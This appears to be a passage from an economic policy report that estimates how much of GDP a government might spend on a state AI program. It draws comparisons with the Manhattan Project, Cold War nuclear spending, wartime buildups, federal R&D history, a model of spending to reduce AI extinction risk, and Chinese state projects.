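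AI accounts for only a small part of the defense budget so far. The 2027 request includes $58.5 billion for AI and for a system that links command across the military services, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*. That is about 4 percent of the total request and 0.18 percent of GDP. Even if the department spent all of it on AI in one year, it would be less than half of the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP.

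### Half a century of nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the closest US example of heavy spending on a single technology sustained for decades. *Atomic Audit*, a 1998 Brookings study edited by Stephen Schwartz, put their cost from 1940 to 1996 at $5.48 trillion in 1996 dollars. This was about 29 percent of all military spending in those years, according to *Nuclear Reckoning*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology.

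Nuclear weapons took roughly 2.3 percent of GDP a year from 1947 to 1996. Defense outlays averaged 6.9 percent of GDP over that period, and nuclear weapons were about a third of military spending excluding World War II. The war years account for about $2.5 trillion of the $18.7 trillion in military spending, and the bomb was a tiny part of wartime spending. Including those years lowers the nuclear share to 29 percent, which would give 2.0 percent of GDP.

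A fair estimate of U.S. nuclear weapons spending is 2.0 to 2.3 percent of GDP a year for fifty years, five or six times the Manhattan Project's peak share. The share probably varied a good deal from year to year. The estimate is a minimum because records for some programs are missing, according to a brief on the Brookings study by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear security. Brookings' *Estimated Minimum Incurred Costs of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Programs, 1940-1996* puts future cleanup and dismantling at another $340 billion.

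The total for nuclear weapons covers far more than bombs, including deploying the weapons, aiming and controlling them, defending against an enemy's, and managing the waste. Physics Today (1998) also lists $3.1 billion for nuclear secrecy. An AI program defined as broadly would include power plants, chip factories, military robots and the defense of data centers, and could cost several times as much as training the models.

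Most U.S. spending on nuclear weapons came after the bomb was invented. The Manhattan Project cost about $20 billion in 1996 dollars, less than half a percent of what the country had spent on nuclear weapons by 1996. The arsenal grew from two weapons in 1945 to more than 32,000. A government that succeeded in building advanced AI might likewise spend far more on using it than on developing it, particularly if a rival had it too. Forecasts based only on the Manhattan Project omit this later spending.

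### Defense as a ceiling for an AI program

The case for using the defense burden as a ceiling is that the country sustained it for so long. Defense spending averaged 9.5 percent of GDP for 21 years, and Congress approved it every year under five presidents of both parties. World War II took a much larger share, but only for a few years. Taxpayers once paid for a defense burden three times today's, and in principle they could again. The difference is more than 6 percent of GDP, or about $2 trillion a year.

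U.S. Cold War defense budgets paid for everything the armed forces did, including wars in Korea and Vietnam. The government drafted many soldiers and could pay them less than volunteers would have accepted, whereas an AI program would have to pay market prices for chips and engineers. Voters accepted the cost because they feared the Soviet Union. They might fear a rival's AI as much, but past defense budgets are not evidence that they would.

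The full defense burden is therefore too high to serve as a ceiling for AI. The nuclear share, 2.0 to 2.3 percent of GDP, is more useful because it shows what the country spent for decades on one technology and everything needed to deploy it, though even this level of spending depended on an equally long rivalry. In today's economy, that share would be roughly $640 billion to $740 billion a year, slightly less than the five largest AI spenders planned to invest in 2026.

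A program at 0.4 percent of GDP would be much easier to fund. CBO expects defense spending to fall by that share of GDP between 2026 and 2036, so Congress could pay for the program by 2036 by keeping combined spending on defense and AI at 2.8 percent of GDP. But the government could not hide the program as it hid the Manhattan Project, which took about 1 percent of defense spending in 1944. An AI program with the same share of GDP would take about 14 percent of today's defense budget.

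## What case histories show about spending above ten percent of GDP

American defense spending has exceeded 10 percent of GDP only during very large wars and in the years just after one of them. The Congressional Research Service puts the peaks at 11.7 percent in the Civil War, 14.1 percent in World War I, 37.5 percent in World War II and 13.2 percent in the Korean War. The peaks in smaller wars were much lower, at 1.9 percent in the Mexican War and 1.5 percent in the Spanish-American War.

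The table compares spending before and after nine events that alarmed a government. The first six led or contributed to spending above ten percent of GDP.

| Event | What the share counts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| US entry into World War I, April 1917 | Federal spending | About 1% (1916) | Over 12% (1918) |
| Fall of France, June 1940 | US defense | 1.7% (fiscal 1940) | 5.6% (fiscal 1941) |
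| Pearl Harbor, December 1941 | US defense | 5.6% (fiscal 1941) | 37.0% (fiscal 1943) |
| Invasion of South Korea, June 1950 | US defense | 5% (fiscal 1950) | 14.2% (fiscal 1953) |
| Attack on Israel, October 1973 | Israeli defense | About 20% | About 30% |
| Invasion of Ukraine, February 2022 | Ukrainian defense | 3.2% (2021) | 34% (2022) |
| Sputnik, October 1957 | Apollo | 0% | 0.4% (fiscal 1966) |
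| Oil embargo, October 1973 | US energy research | Under 0.1% | 0.1% (1980) |
| Attacks of September 2001 | US defense | About 3% | 4.6% (fiscal 2010) |

### The United States in 1917

The United States joined World War I almost three years after it began. In May 1915 a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania*, killing 128 Americans. That November President Woodrow Wilson asked for an extra $1 billion for defense over five years, or about half a percent of GDP a year. Congress went further and voted $685 million for fiscal 1917, up from $258 million the year before, but this was still only a little over 1 percent of GDP.

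Germany resumed unrestricted submarine warfare in January 1917 and offered Mexico an alliance, and Congress declared war on April 6. The economist Edwin Seligman predicted in the *New York Times* that the war would cost $10 billion a year. Ramey (2016), in *Defense News Shocks, 1889*, used press reports like this to estimate how much future defense spending the public expected at each date. By her estimate, Wilson's 1915 program added $0.9 billion to expected spending and the declaration of war added $18.1 billion. These estimates depend on many judgment calls, but the difference is twentyfold, so errors in them probably wouldn't change which event added more.

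Federal spending rose from $477 million in 1916 to $8.45 billion in 1918, according to the economic historian Hugh Rockoff. Congress paid for part of this with the federal income tax, introduced only in 1913. In 1917 it set a rate of 67 percent on an income of $1.5 million. Only 5 percent of the population paid income tax, but revenue rose from $809 million to $3.6 billion in a year, according to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the war. The Treasury borrowed most of the rest.

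### From the fall of France to Pearl Harbor

The United States spent 1.7 percent of GDP on defense in fiscal 1940, which ended eight days after France signed an armistice with Germany. It spent 5.6 percent in fiscal 1941, which fell entirely between France's defeat and the attack on Pearl Harbor.

This first stage of rearmament needed little new taxation. *Federal Receipts and Outlays*, a compilation of budget data, shows that defense spending rose by 3.9 percentage points of GDP between 1940 and 1941, while total federal outlays rose only from 9.8 to 12.0 percent. Other spending fell by 1.7 points as a share of GDP, partly because GDP grew. Receipts rose by 0.8 points and the deficit by 1.3.

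The United States probably passed ten percent before Japan attacked it in December 1941. Defense spending was 11.9 percent of GDP in calendar 1941 in the national accounts, and the country was at war for less than four weeks of that year. If spending in those weeks ran at the average rate for 1942, it still averaged between 9 and 10 percent of GDP over the rest of 1941. Spending rose all year, so it was almost certainly above ten percent by the autumn.

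Americans were still divided over the war in August 1941, when the House of Representatives extended the draft by a vote of 203 to 202. German victories in Europe had started the military buildup before Pearl Harbor, but the attack ended the disagreement and raised military spending from about a tenth of GDP to more than a third.

### NSC-68 and the Korean War

The Korean War is the clearest case of an event setting off a buildup that had already been planned. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and Mao Zedong's communists took power in China that October. President Harry Truman asked for a review of American strategy, and in April 1950 he received NSC-68, a secret report to the National Security Council written mainly by Paul Nitze and his staff at the State Department. NSC-68 called for a rapid military buildup and argued that in an emergency the United States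 could put more than half of its resources into military purposes and foreign aid.

NSC-68, the report by Nitze's group, gave no cost estimate. Truman was trying to hold the defense budget to around $13 billion, so he withheld his approval and asked what the program would cost. North Korea invaded the South on June 25, and he approved the report's conclusions in September.

Fiscal 1950 ended five days after the invasion, which makes spending before and after it unusually easy to compare. Defense outlays were $13.7 billion in fiscal 1950, $23.6 billion in 1951, $46.1 billion in 1952 and $52.8 billion in 1953, according to the Office of Management and Budget's *The Budget for Fiscal Year 1997, Historical Tables*.

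Defense spending rose by about 8 percentage points of GDP between 1950 and 1952. The Korean War accounted for 4.2 points, and the rest paid for the wider buildup that Nitze wanted, including forces in Europe. That buildup is why spending stayed near 10 percent of GDP for years after the 1953 armistice.

Nitze's argument alone had not raised the budget, even though the public already knew about the Soviet bomb. But once the invasion made Congress willing to spend, the administration had a program ready that was much larger than the war required. Advocates of a state AI program could prepare in the same way, so spending after a crisis may not match the size of the crisis.

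### Israel and Ukraine

Israel spent roughly a tenth of GDP on defense before the Six-Day War of 1967 and about a fifth in the years that followed. The 1973 war, which began when Egypt and Syria attacked in October, raised the share to about 30 percent. It was therefore the 1967 war that took Israel past ten percent, although the 1973 war is usually cited.

Ukraine's military spending grew by 640 percent after inflation in 2022, the largest one-year increase on record, according to SIPRI's *World military expenditure reaches new record high as European spending surges* (2023). If the economy had stayed the same size, that would have raised military spending from 3.2 to about 24 percent of GDP. It reached 34 percent because the invasion also shrank the economy.

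Ukraine could not have paid for its military spending alone. In 2024, all of its tax revenue went to the military, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine recorded the world's highest military burden in 2024, think tank reports*. According to SIPRI, military spending rose to 40 percent of GDP in 2025, when foreign partners gave or lent $52.2 billion to support the state budget. That support equaled about a quarter of Ukraine's GDP.

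Ukraine had also been at war before 2022. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and backed an armed revolt in the east. Despite losing territory to a much stronger neighbor, Ukraine spent only 3.7 percent of GDP on its military in 2016. The share passed ten percent only when Russia threatened the whole country.

### Alarms that led to much less

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. The United States was then spending about 10 percent of GDP on defense, and the share fell to 7.2 percent by 1965. Congress decided to fund Apollo in 1961, after the Soviet Union had also put the first human in space. Apollo's spending peaked in 1966 at 0.4 percent of GDP.

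The energy crisis of the 1970s hurt American households far more directly than Sputnik did, but spending on energy research never exceeded 0.1 percent of GDP. The Congressional Research Service noted that energy research lacked a single goal, whereas officials could turn the fear of Soviet dominance in space into one task, landing on the Moon.

The attacks of September 2001 are the strongest counterexample to the idea that alarm leads to large increases in spending. Terrorists killed almost 3,000 people on American soil, and the House authorized military force by 420 votes to 1, yet defense spending rose by less than 2 percentage points of GDP over nine years. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan cost more than $1 trillion by 2010, but only 1.2 percent of GDP in 2008, their most expensive year.

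### Pandemic relief

The Covid-19 pandemic seems to show that a government can spend more than a tenth of GDP without a war. In March 2020 Congress passed a relief act worth about $2.2 trillion, roughly 10 percent of GDP, with a Senate vote of 96 to 0. The federal deficit reached 14.5 percent of GDP in 2020 and 12.0 percent in 2021, the highest in 79 years, according to FSU IGC (2026), a policy group at Florida State University. In 2020 the government spent $1.90 for every dollar it raised in taxes.

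Most of this money was transfers, such as checks to households, unemployment benefits and forgivable loans to small businesses. A transfer moves purchasing power from one group to another, and the recipients decide what to buy, so the government did not need a tenth of the country's workers and factories, as it would have for a war. It could also send checks within weeks, while a program that needs new power plants and chip factories has to wait until they are built.

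Operation Warp Speed, which paid companies to develop and manufacture vaccines, was the part of the pandemic response most like a technology program, but its budget was only about $18 billion by late 2020, less than 0.1 percent of GDP. The pandemic is therefore good evidence that Congress can borrow quickly in an emergency, but not that it would spend a tenth of GDP on chips.

### Which conditions mattered

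Every time a country in the table passed ten percent of GDP, an open war was under way, though not always on that country's own soil. The United States rearmed in 1941 because of a war in Europe and in 1950 because of one in Korea. The 2001 attacks on the United States did not push its spending above ten percent.

How much a visible enemy raised spending depended mainly on the size of its armed forces. Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union had large forces that were expensive to match, while al-Qaeda had no fleet or air force. American energy research was a response to oil prices and had no enemy to match.

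Large buildups depended less on wide political agreement than it first appears. Fifty members of the House voted against war in 1917, and the country was bitterly divided in 1941 as defense spending passed ten percent of GDP. The 2001 votes were nearly unanimous, but the spending increase was small. In the large buildups, agreement often came after spending had begun to rise.

Even under threat, a government can spend only what its power to tax and borrow allows. British troops burned Washington in the War of 1812, but American defense spending peaked at only 2.7 percent of GDP. The federal government then depended largely on customs duties, which the war reduced, and it had trouble selling bonds. Ukraine had a milder form of this problem and solved it with foreign money. The United States today could borrow enough for a large AI program, although its debt is already close to a year's GDP.

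The cases are few, and most are famous because the spending was so large, so they support only a modest conclusion. A forecaster who expects a state to spend more than ten percent of GDP on AI should also expect a war between major powers. Even then, most of the wartime spending would probably go to the armed forces as a whole rather than to AI specifically.

### Why spending stays higher afterward

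Government spending usually falls after a crisis, but often stays above its earlier level. In *The Growth of Public Expenditure in the United Kingdom* (1961), the economists Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman argued that in normal times voters hold spending down because they will tolerate only so much tax. A war pushes taxes above that level, people get used to them, and the government keeps part of the revenue for other purposes when peace returns. They called this the "displacement effect", a term unrelated to the state displacing private buyers.

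Higgs put more weight on government powers and public beliefs. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), he argued that officials gain new authority in an emergency and lose only part of it later. By then courts have approved the new powers, agencies have staff and clients who want to keep them, and the public sees them as normal. The next crisis starts from this higher base, so government ratchets upward.

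American budgets after World War II fit the tax explanation better at first. Receipts stayed at more than twice their 1940 share of GDP. But outlays had fallen to 11.5 percent of GDP by 1948, not far above the 9.8 percent of 1940, according to the Office of Management and Budget's *The Budget for Fiscal Year 2001, Historical Tables*. The government ran surpluses from 1947 to 1949. It kept its ability to collect taxes, and the Cold War gave it a reason to use that ability.

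The Manhattan Project's institutions illustrate Higgs's argument. Congress transferred the project's plants to the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946, merged the commission's research into a new energy agency in 1974, and made that agency part of the Department of Energy in 1977. An emergency AI program could also leave behind a permanent agency. Under either theory, though, a particular program may fail to keep its budget, as Apollo did.

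### Forecasts of political alarm about AI

The best-known forecast of a large state AI program comes from *IV. The Project*, a 2024 essay in *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The essay predicted that the mood in Washington would become somber "somewhere around 26/27", that officials would start asking whether the country needed a Manhattan Project for AI, and that some form of government project would be under way by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner expected Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power.

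Aschenbrenner thought several things might cause the alarm, including AI that helps novices make biological weapons, AI that hacks critical systems on its own, and the discovery of Chinese spies in American AI companies. He thought the government might work with the companies through contracts, as the Pentagon does with Boeing, and would not have to nationalize them.

His model for the speed of the response was March 2020, when Congress went from inaction to spending more than 10 percent of GDP within weeks. The comparison is reasonable for how fast the political mood can change, but misleading for how fast the money can be spent, because AI investment needs chips and power plants and relief checks do not. His "trillions" is also a smaller share of GDP than it may sound. Two trillion dollars spent over four years would be about 1.6 percent of GDP a year, less than the United States spent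 on nuclear weapons during the Cold War.

AI's military importance does not by itself lead to a national project. Armies cannot fight without electricity, steel or jet engines, but no government built a Manhattan Project for electricity. Governments usually buy such things from private industry and keep only the last few steps secret, such as the design of a particular bomber. Nuclear weapons are an exception, because the state controls much more of the work. Whether AI is another exception depends partly on how much has to be added to a model before it is useful in war. If a general model needs secret data and special tools, the state can protect those and leave the data centers in private hands. The state has a much stronger reason to take control of a system that can do almost any military task by itself.

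Even then, control need not cost the government much. It could restrict who uses the most capable models, or put its own officials inside the companies, without paying for the chips. Aschenbrenner could therefore be right that the state will get involved, even if spending never reaches the trillions he predicts.

By late 2026, AI had become a national political issue, but mostly for reasons other than the ones he gave. The law firm WilmerHale reported in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, published that November, that candidates in the midterm elections had campaigned on lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Democrats won both houses of Congress. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an analysis published by Transformer the same month, concluded that AI had decided few races but that strong AI legislation was now much more likely.

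These worries are about AI itself, and they are reasons for regulation and perhaps for fewer data centers. In 1917, 1941 and 1950, Americans feared a foreign army, and the obvious response was to build a larger army of their own.

U.S. relations with China also look different from those with the Soviet Union in 1950. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. After meeting Xi Jinping in November, President Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Such talks make an early emergency program somewhat less likely, but they do not rule out a buildup. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their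 long-range nuclear weapons in 1972, when defense still took more than 5 percent of American GDP. Aschenbrenner's forecast also still has until 2028 to come true.

### What the risk of death could justify

Some economists study how much a government should spend on AI, rather than how much it will. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) covers only spending that lowers the chance of AI killing everyone, so its figures don't apply to spending on building AI.

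The argument starts from the value American agencies put on preventing a death, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. If the danger is 10 to 20 years away, the country could spread the cost by spending 5 to 10 percent of GDP a year, provided the spending worked.

To allow for how well it works, Jones derived a formula for the best share of income to spend, s:

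s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here δ is the risk of extinction, V is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones used cautious values of 1 percent for δ, 180 for V and 0.01 for η. Multiplying them gives 1.8 percent, and the best share of GDP is a little under that.

His full model gives much larger numbers. In the main version, the risk is 1 percent over ten years, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. If the initial risk is half as large, the best share falls to 8.3 percent. These figures don't count people not yet born, and giving weight to one future generation raises the main figure to 29.5 percent.

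Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the runs, but zero in 33 percent.

The zeros come from cases where the risk is small or money does little to reduce it. In the main version, the first dollar spent on safety yields about three dollars' worth of benefit. If spending were five times less effective, that dollar would yield only about 60 cents, and the government should spend nothing. Nobody has measured how effective safety spending is, so Jones had to assume a number that heavily affects the result. The model also ignores shortages. At 15.8 percent of GDP, the United States would be spending about $5 trillion a year on safety, and it is hard to see how it could find enough qualified people.

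The 1 percent risk is easier to defend. Jones cited a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. People who think those estimates are far too high could still accept his conclusion that large spending is worthwhile, as long as they think it would reduce the risk.

Jones supported his argument with the pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP in lost output, not counting relief money, to limit a disease that killed about 0.3 percent of the people it threatened. His own method would have justified giving up much more. In 2020 he and two colleagues calculated that avoiding Covid deaths altogether would have been worth 28 percent of GDP, assuming a death rate of 0.44 percent. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since lockdowns prevented only some deaths, but they suggest that a country may give up far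 less than such a calculation would justify, even when people are already dying.

In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said he could not give an exact spending figure but that the right one was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". He suggested at least 1 percent of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, and proposed a tax on AI chips to fund safety research. One percent would be two and a half times Apollo's peak share of GDP. The United States spent 2 percent of GDP on nuclear weapons for decades to prevent a war that did not happen, but its rival had them too.

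## What research statistics show about federal spending since 1940

Federal spending on research and development (R&D) peaked in 1964 at about 2 percent of GDP and had fallen to a little over 0.6 percent by 2024. These totals cover every agency and every field. In the table, the shares for 1949 to 2004 come from the Office of Management and Budget's *Summary of Outlays for the Conduct of Research and Development*. The 2024 share comes from the National Science Foundation's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics. The 1940 share is a rough estimate.

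| Year | Point in the record | Federal R&D as share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | Before the war | About 0.1% |
| 1949 | After the war | 0.3% |
| 1958 | Year after Sputnik | 0.7% |
| 1964 | Peak | 2.2% |
| 1983 | Low after Apollo | 1.0% |
| 1986 | 1980s defense buildup | 1.2% |
| 2000 | Low after the Cold War | 0.8% |
| 2004 | Buildup after the 2001 attacks | 1.0% |
| 2024 | Latest full year | 0.63% |

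### From 1940 to the peak

Before World War II, the federal government paid for little research outside farming, public health, aeronautics and surveys of its own land, according to Rowberg's *Federal R&D Funding* (1998). The economists Jonathan Gruber and Simon Johnson, quoted in Nintil's *US Federal R&D spending decline*, wrote that federal research funding increased twentyfold between 1940 and 1964. If they meant funding as a share of GDP, that share was about 0.1 percent in 1940. They probably didn't mean dollars, because that would put federal research spending in 1940 at about $700 million, two-fifths of defense spending.

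The wartime peak in federal research spending is hard to determine because the budget office's table begins in 1949. The Manhattan Project alone took 0.41 percent of GDP in 1944, so the peak was higher than that if the project's factories count as research, though most of them would not count today.

In July 1945 Vannevar Bush, who ran the wartime research office, urged President Truman to keep funding research in peacetime. Federal research spending never returned to its prewar share of GDP, another case of spending that stayed higher after a crisis.

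The budget office's figures then show research outlays doubling in one year, from $3.2 billion in 1958 to $6.4 billion in 1959. Much of the jump is probably a change in bookkeeping rather than a response to Sputnik. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Federal R&D Funding, by Budget Function* (2026) gives obligations instead of outlays, and these rose by less than half, from $4.6 billion to $6.7 billion. Nearly all of the 1958 gap between the two sources is in defense, and most of it disappears in 1959. Federal research spending in 1958 was therefore probably closer to 0.9 percent of GDP than to 0.7 percent.

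Official sources also differ on the height of the peak. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics puts it at 1.86 percent of GDP, also in 1964. That implies spending of about $12.7 billion, compared with the budget office's $13.8 billion, and this difference in spending accounts for about half of the gap between the two percentages. The rest comes from the budget office's use of fiscal years and an older, lower estimate of GDP. Either way, research made up a far larger share of federal outlays in 1964 (11.6 percent) than it does today (less than 3 percent).

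### What the peak paid for

The breakdown for 1964 and 1987 comes from the Office of Management and Budget's *Composition of Outlays for the Conduct of Research and Development*. The 2024 column uses budget authority figures from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics.

| Share of federal R&D | 1964 | 1987 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | 57% | 70% | 53% |
| Space (NASA in 1964 and 1987) | 27% | 6% | 6% |
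| Health | 5% | 11% | 25% |
| Everything else | 11% | 13% | 17% |

NASA spending was about 0.6 percent of GDP in 1964, and defense research spending was 1.2 percent. NASA's share of the federal research budget peaked at 36 percent in 1966. Apollo spending that year was $3.0 billion, a fifth of all federal research spending.

The budget office did not list missiles separately, so their cost has to be estimated. Defense research took about 0.6 percent of GDP in 1956, when the long-range missile programs were still young, and had about doubled by 1964. If missiles accounted for all the growth, missiles and NASA together made up a little more than half of the 1964 peak. This estimate is rough because some missile work had begun by 1956 and some of the later growth paid for other weapons.

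Almost all of the decline since 1964 came from defense and space. Between 1964 and 2024, defense research fell by about 0.9 percentage points of GDP and space research by more than 0.5, while health research rose slightly. Congress cut NASA's funding as Apollo wound down, and the Vietnam War, Medicare and Medicaid competed for the money. After adjusting for inflation, though, federal research spending almost doubled over the same period, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*.

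### The latest budgets

The newest totals include research facilities as well as research. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026) puts them at $202.3 billion for fiscal 2024 and an estimated $192.2 billion for 2025. For 2026 the President proposed cutting research at the National Institutes of Health by 41 percent and at the National Science Foundation by 55 percent. Congress mostly refused, raising health research by 1 percent and cutting the National Science Foundation by 3 percent. It also raised defense research by 3 percent and cut NASA by 2 percent.

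If the 2026 total is between $190 billion and $200 billion, it will be about 0.6 percent of GDP. The administration also expected $37.1 billion for defense research from the 2025 reconciliation act, which would bring the share to about 0.7 percent.

The White House has again asked for sharp cuts in 2027, CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb* reports. The same request includes $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers (Buntz, 2026, *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding*). That is about 1 percent of what a state AI program at 0.4 percent of GDP would cost.

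### Business research

Businesses now fund about four times as much research as the federal government. Their research spending rose from less than 1 percent of GDP in 1964 to about 2.5 percent, or roughly $740 billion, in 2024. It overtook federal research spending in 1981, according to ITIF's *Federal Support for R&D Continues Its Ignominious Slide* (2019). The country therefore spent a larger share of GDP on research in 2024 (3.4 percent) than in 1964 (2.8 percent), when federal research spending peaked relative to GDP.

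The $740 billion is mostly separate from the $755 billion that the five largest AI spenders planned to invest in 2026, because companies record new data centers as capital investment, while research spending consists largely of salaries, materials and other running costs.

Business money does not replace every kind of federal research. ITIF found that most of the growth in business research was in later-stage development. The federal government still paid for 40.6 percent of basic research in 2024, more than any other funder, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*.

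Companies carried out 57 percent of federally funded research in 1964 and 19 percent in 2024. Tax breaks for research, which the federal totals leave out, have partly replaced contracts. The Aspen Economic Strategy Group's *Seven Recent Developments in US Science Funding* (2023) cites an official estimate of more than $80 billion for these tax breaks from 2020 to 2024, or less than 0.1 percent of GDP a year.

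### What counts as research

Federal statisticians define R&D as creative and systematic work that adds to knowledge or finds new uses for it. Basic research has no particular use in view, applied research has a practical aim, and experimental development turns knowledge into new or better products. R&D spending includes building and testing prototypes, a laboratory's running costs, and minor equipment such as personal computers, but excludes tooling and production facilities.

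The 0.63 percent excludes spending on buildings and major equipment for research, which is counted separately as "R&D plant" and came to $16.9 billion in 2024.

Little of the spending on a program that mainly bought data centers would therefore count as R&D. Suppose a state AI program cost 0.4 percent of GDP, or about $127 billion a year, and spent three-quarters of that on its own data centers. Only about $32 billion, or 0.1 percent of GDP, would appear as R&D. The data centers would count as R&D plant if the program used them for research, but would not appear in the research statistics at all if it used them to run finished models for other agencies. If the program instead rented computing power for research, the rent would probably count as R&D because it is a running cost, and the same program's reported R&D could be several times larger.

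By this standard, most of the Manhattan Project was not research either. Research received less than 8 percent of the project's total spending. If its share was the same in 1944, research spending on the project that year was about 0.03 percent of GDP.

The definition has also narrowed. Since fiscal 2017 the official totals have left out most work on upgrading weapons already in service. In 2024 the Defense Department had about $51 billion for this work and for some software projects that the totals also exclude. Adding this money back would raise federal research to about 0.8 percent of GDP, so the decline since 1964 is somewhat smaller than it looks.

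### A return to the 1960s peak

In today's economy, raising federal research from 0.63 to 1.86 percent of GDP would cost about $390 billion more a year. The budget office puts the peak higher, at 2.2 percent, which would make the increase about $500 billion. Counting the $51 billion of defense work as research lowers the first figure to about $340 billion.

The peak in total federal research spending sets a much lower ceiling for an AI program than the defense burden does. If every other field kept its current funding, an AI program could take about 1.2 percent of GDP, twice NASA's share in 1964, before total research spending passed that peak. By the budget office's figures, research spending stayed near the peak, at or above 1.9 percent of GDP, for only six years, from 1963 to 1968.

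The ceiling applies only to spending that counts as research, so a government could stay well below it and still spend a great deal on data centers. For a program that also builds and runs AI systems on a large scale, the nuclear weapons share is still the better ceiling.

### What federal research has yielded

The effects of research spending are hard to measure because the benefits take years to appear and Congress may raise budgets for reasons that also affect the economy. In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) tried to address this by examining the major changes in research funding since World War II at five agencies: the Defense and Energy departments, NASA, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation. They looked for changes that were largely unexpected and had no other obvious link to productivity, which is the part of output that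 the amount of labor and capital does not explain. They then used quarterly data from 1948 to 2021 to follow business productivity for up to 15 years after each change.

An increase in nondefense research funding that raised the government's stock of R&D by 1 percent eventually raised productivity by about 0.2 percent. The effect became clear after 8 to 15 years. Part of it was indirect, because state and local governments also built more schools, roads and power systems after these increases. Excluding that construction's effect, Fieldhouse and Mertens estimated that 1 percent more nondefense R&D capital raises output by about 0.06 percent.

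This capital averaged 3.9 percent of GDP, so increasing it by 1 percent cost 0.039 percent of GDP. Dividing 0.06 by 0.039 gives a return of about $1.50 a year for each dollar of capital. Their full estimates range from 140 to 210 percent, and they credit nondefense research with at least a fifth of business productivity growth since the war.

Returns this high are surprising, and the estimates rely on one country's history and on effects that appear after long, uncertain delays. Other methods support a similar conclusion, however. In a 2024 study cited by Fieldhouse and Mertens, Dyèvre used company and patent data and attributed about a third of the postwar slowdown in productivity growth to the decline in federal research.

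Fieldhouse and Mertens found little evidence that defense research produced a lasting gain in productivity within 15 years. One possible reason is secrecy, which keeps other companies from using the results. Another is that more of the money goes to developing particular products and less to basic research. The benefits may also take longer to appear. Other researchers have found gains from military research. For example, a 2023 study by Gross and Sampat linked research programs in World War II to the later growth of local technology clusters.

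NASA received most of the additional nondefense money in the study, followed by the National Institutes of Health. A secret AI program for military purposes would be more like defense research, so the 140 to 210 percent returns are a poor guide to how much it would return to the wider economy.

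## What Chinese state projects suggest about a Chinese AI effort

The largest Chinese state project relative to GDP was the Third Front, a secret program of the 1960s and 1970s to build heavy industry in the interior. It took about 4.7 percent of GDP a year, far more than any recent Chinese project and roughly twice the share the United States spent on nuclear weapons during the Cold War.

The shares below are averages, calculated by dividing each project's cost by China's total GDP over the years the project took, using the government's latest revised figures.

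| Project | Years | Cost (bn yuan) | Total GDP (trn yuan) | Average share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | 1955–64 | 10.7 | 1.24 | 0.9% |
| Third Front | 1965–80 | 205 | 4.37 | 4.7% |
| Three Gorges Dam | 1993–2009 | 208 | 248 | 0.08% |
| South-North Water Transfer, first stage | 2003–14 | about 300 | 439 | 0.07% |
| High-speed rail | 2008–19 | about 4,500 | 765 | 0.6% |
| Yarlung Tsangpo dam | 2025–34 | 1,200 | 1,402 | 0.09% |

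The last row assumes ten years of construction, with GDP staying at its 2025 level. If the economy grows, the share will be lower.

### The bomb and the missiles

Mao Zedong's government decided to build an atomic bomb in January 1955 and tested one in October 1964. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* puts the cost at roughly 10.7 billion yuan in 1957 prices. SpaceDaily's *60 Years Since Launch of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Program* gives a Western estimate of $4.1 billion. The two figures match at the official 1957 exchange rate, so they are probably the same estimate in different currencies.

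In *What Has Their Bomb Cost the Chinese?* (1966), Barnett, an Army engineer studying at the US Army War College, instead listed the plants and staff a bomb program needs and priced them at American costs. He estimated that the program cost $2.5 billion from 1957 to 1964, or 0.7 percent of China's GNP, and $470 million in the latest year, or 1.1 percent. The one-year figure is the better comparison with the Manhattan Project's peak of 0.4 percent, but it may be too high because Chinese labor was much cheaper than American labor.

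GNP itself was uncertain. Barnett used an American estimate of about $340 billion for the eight years, or 850 billion yuan at his exchange rate. China's current figures give 1,044 billion yuan of GDP for the same years, which would lower his average share from 0.7 to 0.6 percent. The cost estimates he collected for the Chinese program varied far more, from $250 million to as much as $6.8 billion.

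None of these totals includes missiles or bombers. The CIA's *Cost of the Program*, a secret report from the mid-1960s, projected that delivery systems would cost more than warheads and estimated that all Chinese military and related spending might be near 10 percent of GNP. The bomb and the missiles together therefore took between 1 and 10 percent of GNP, probably much closer to 1, because China also had to support a very large army.

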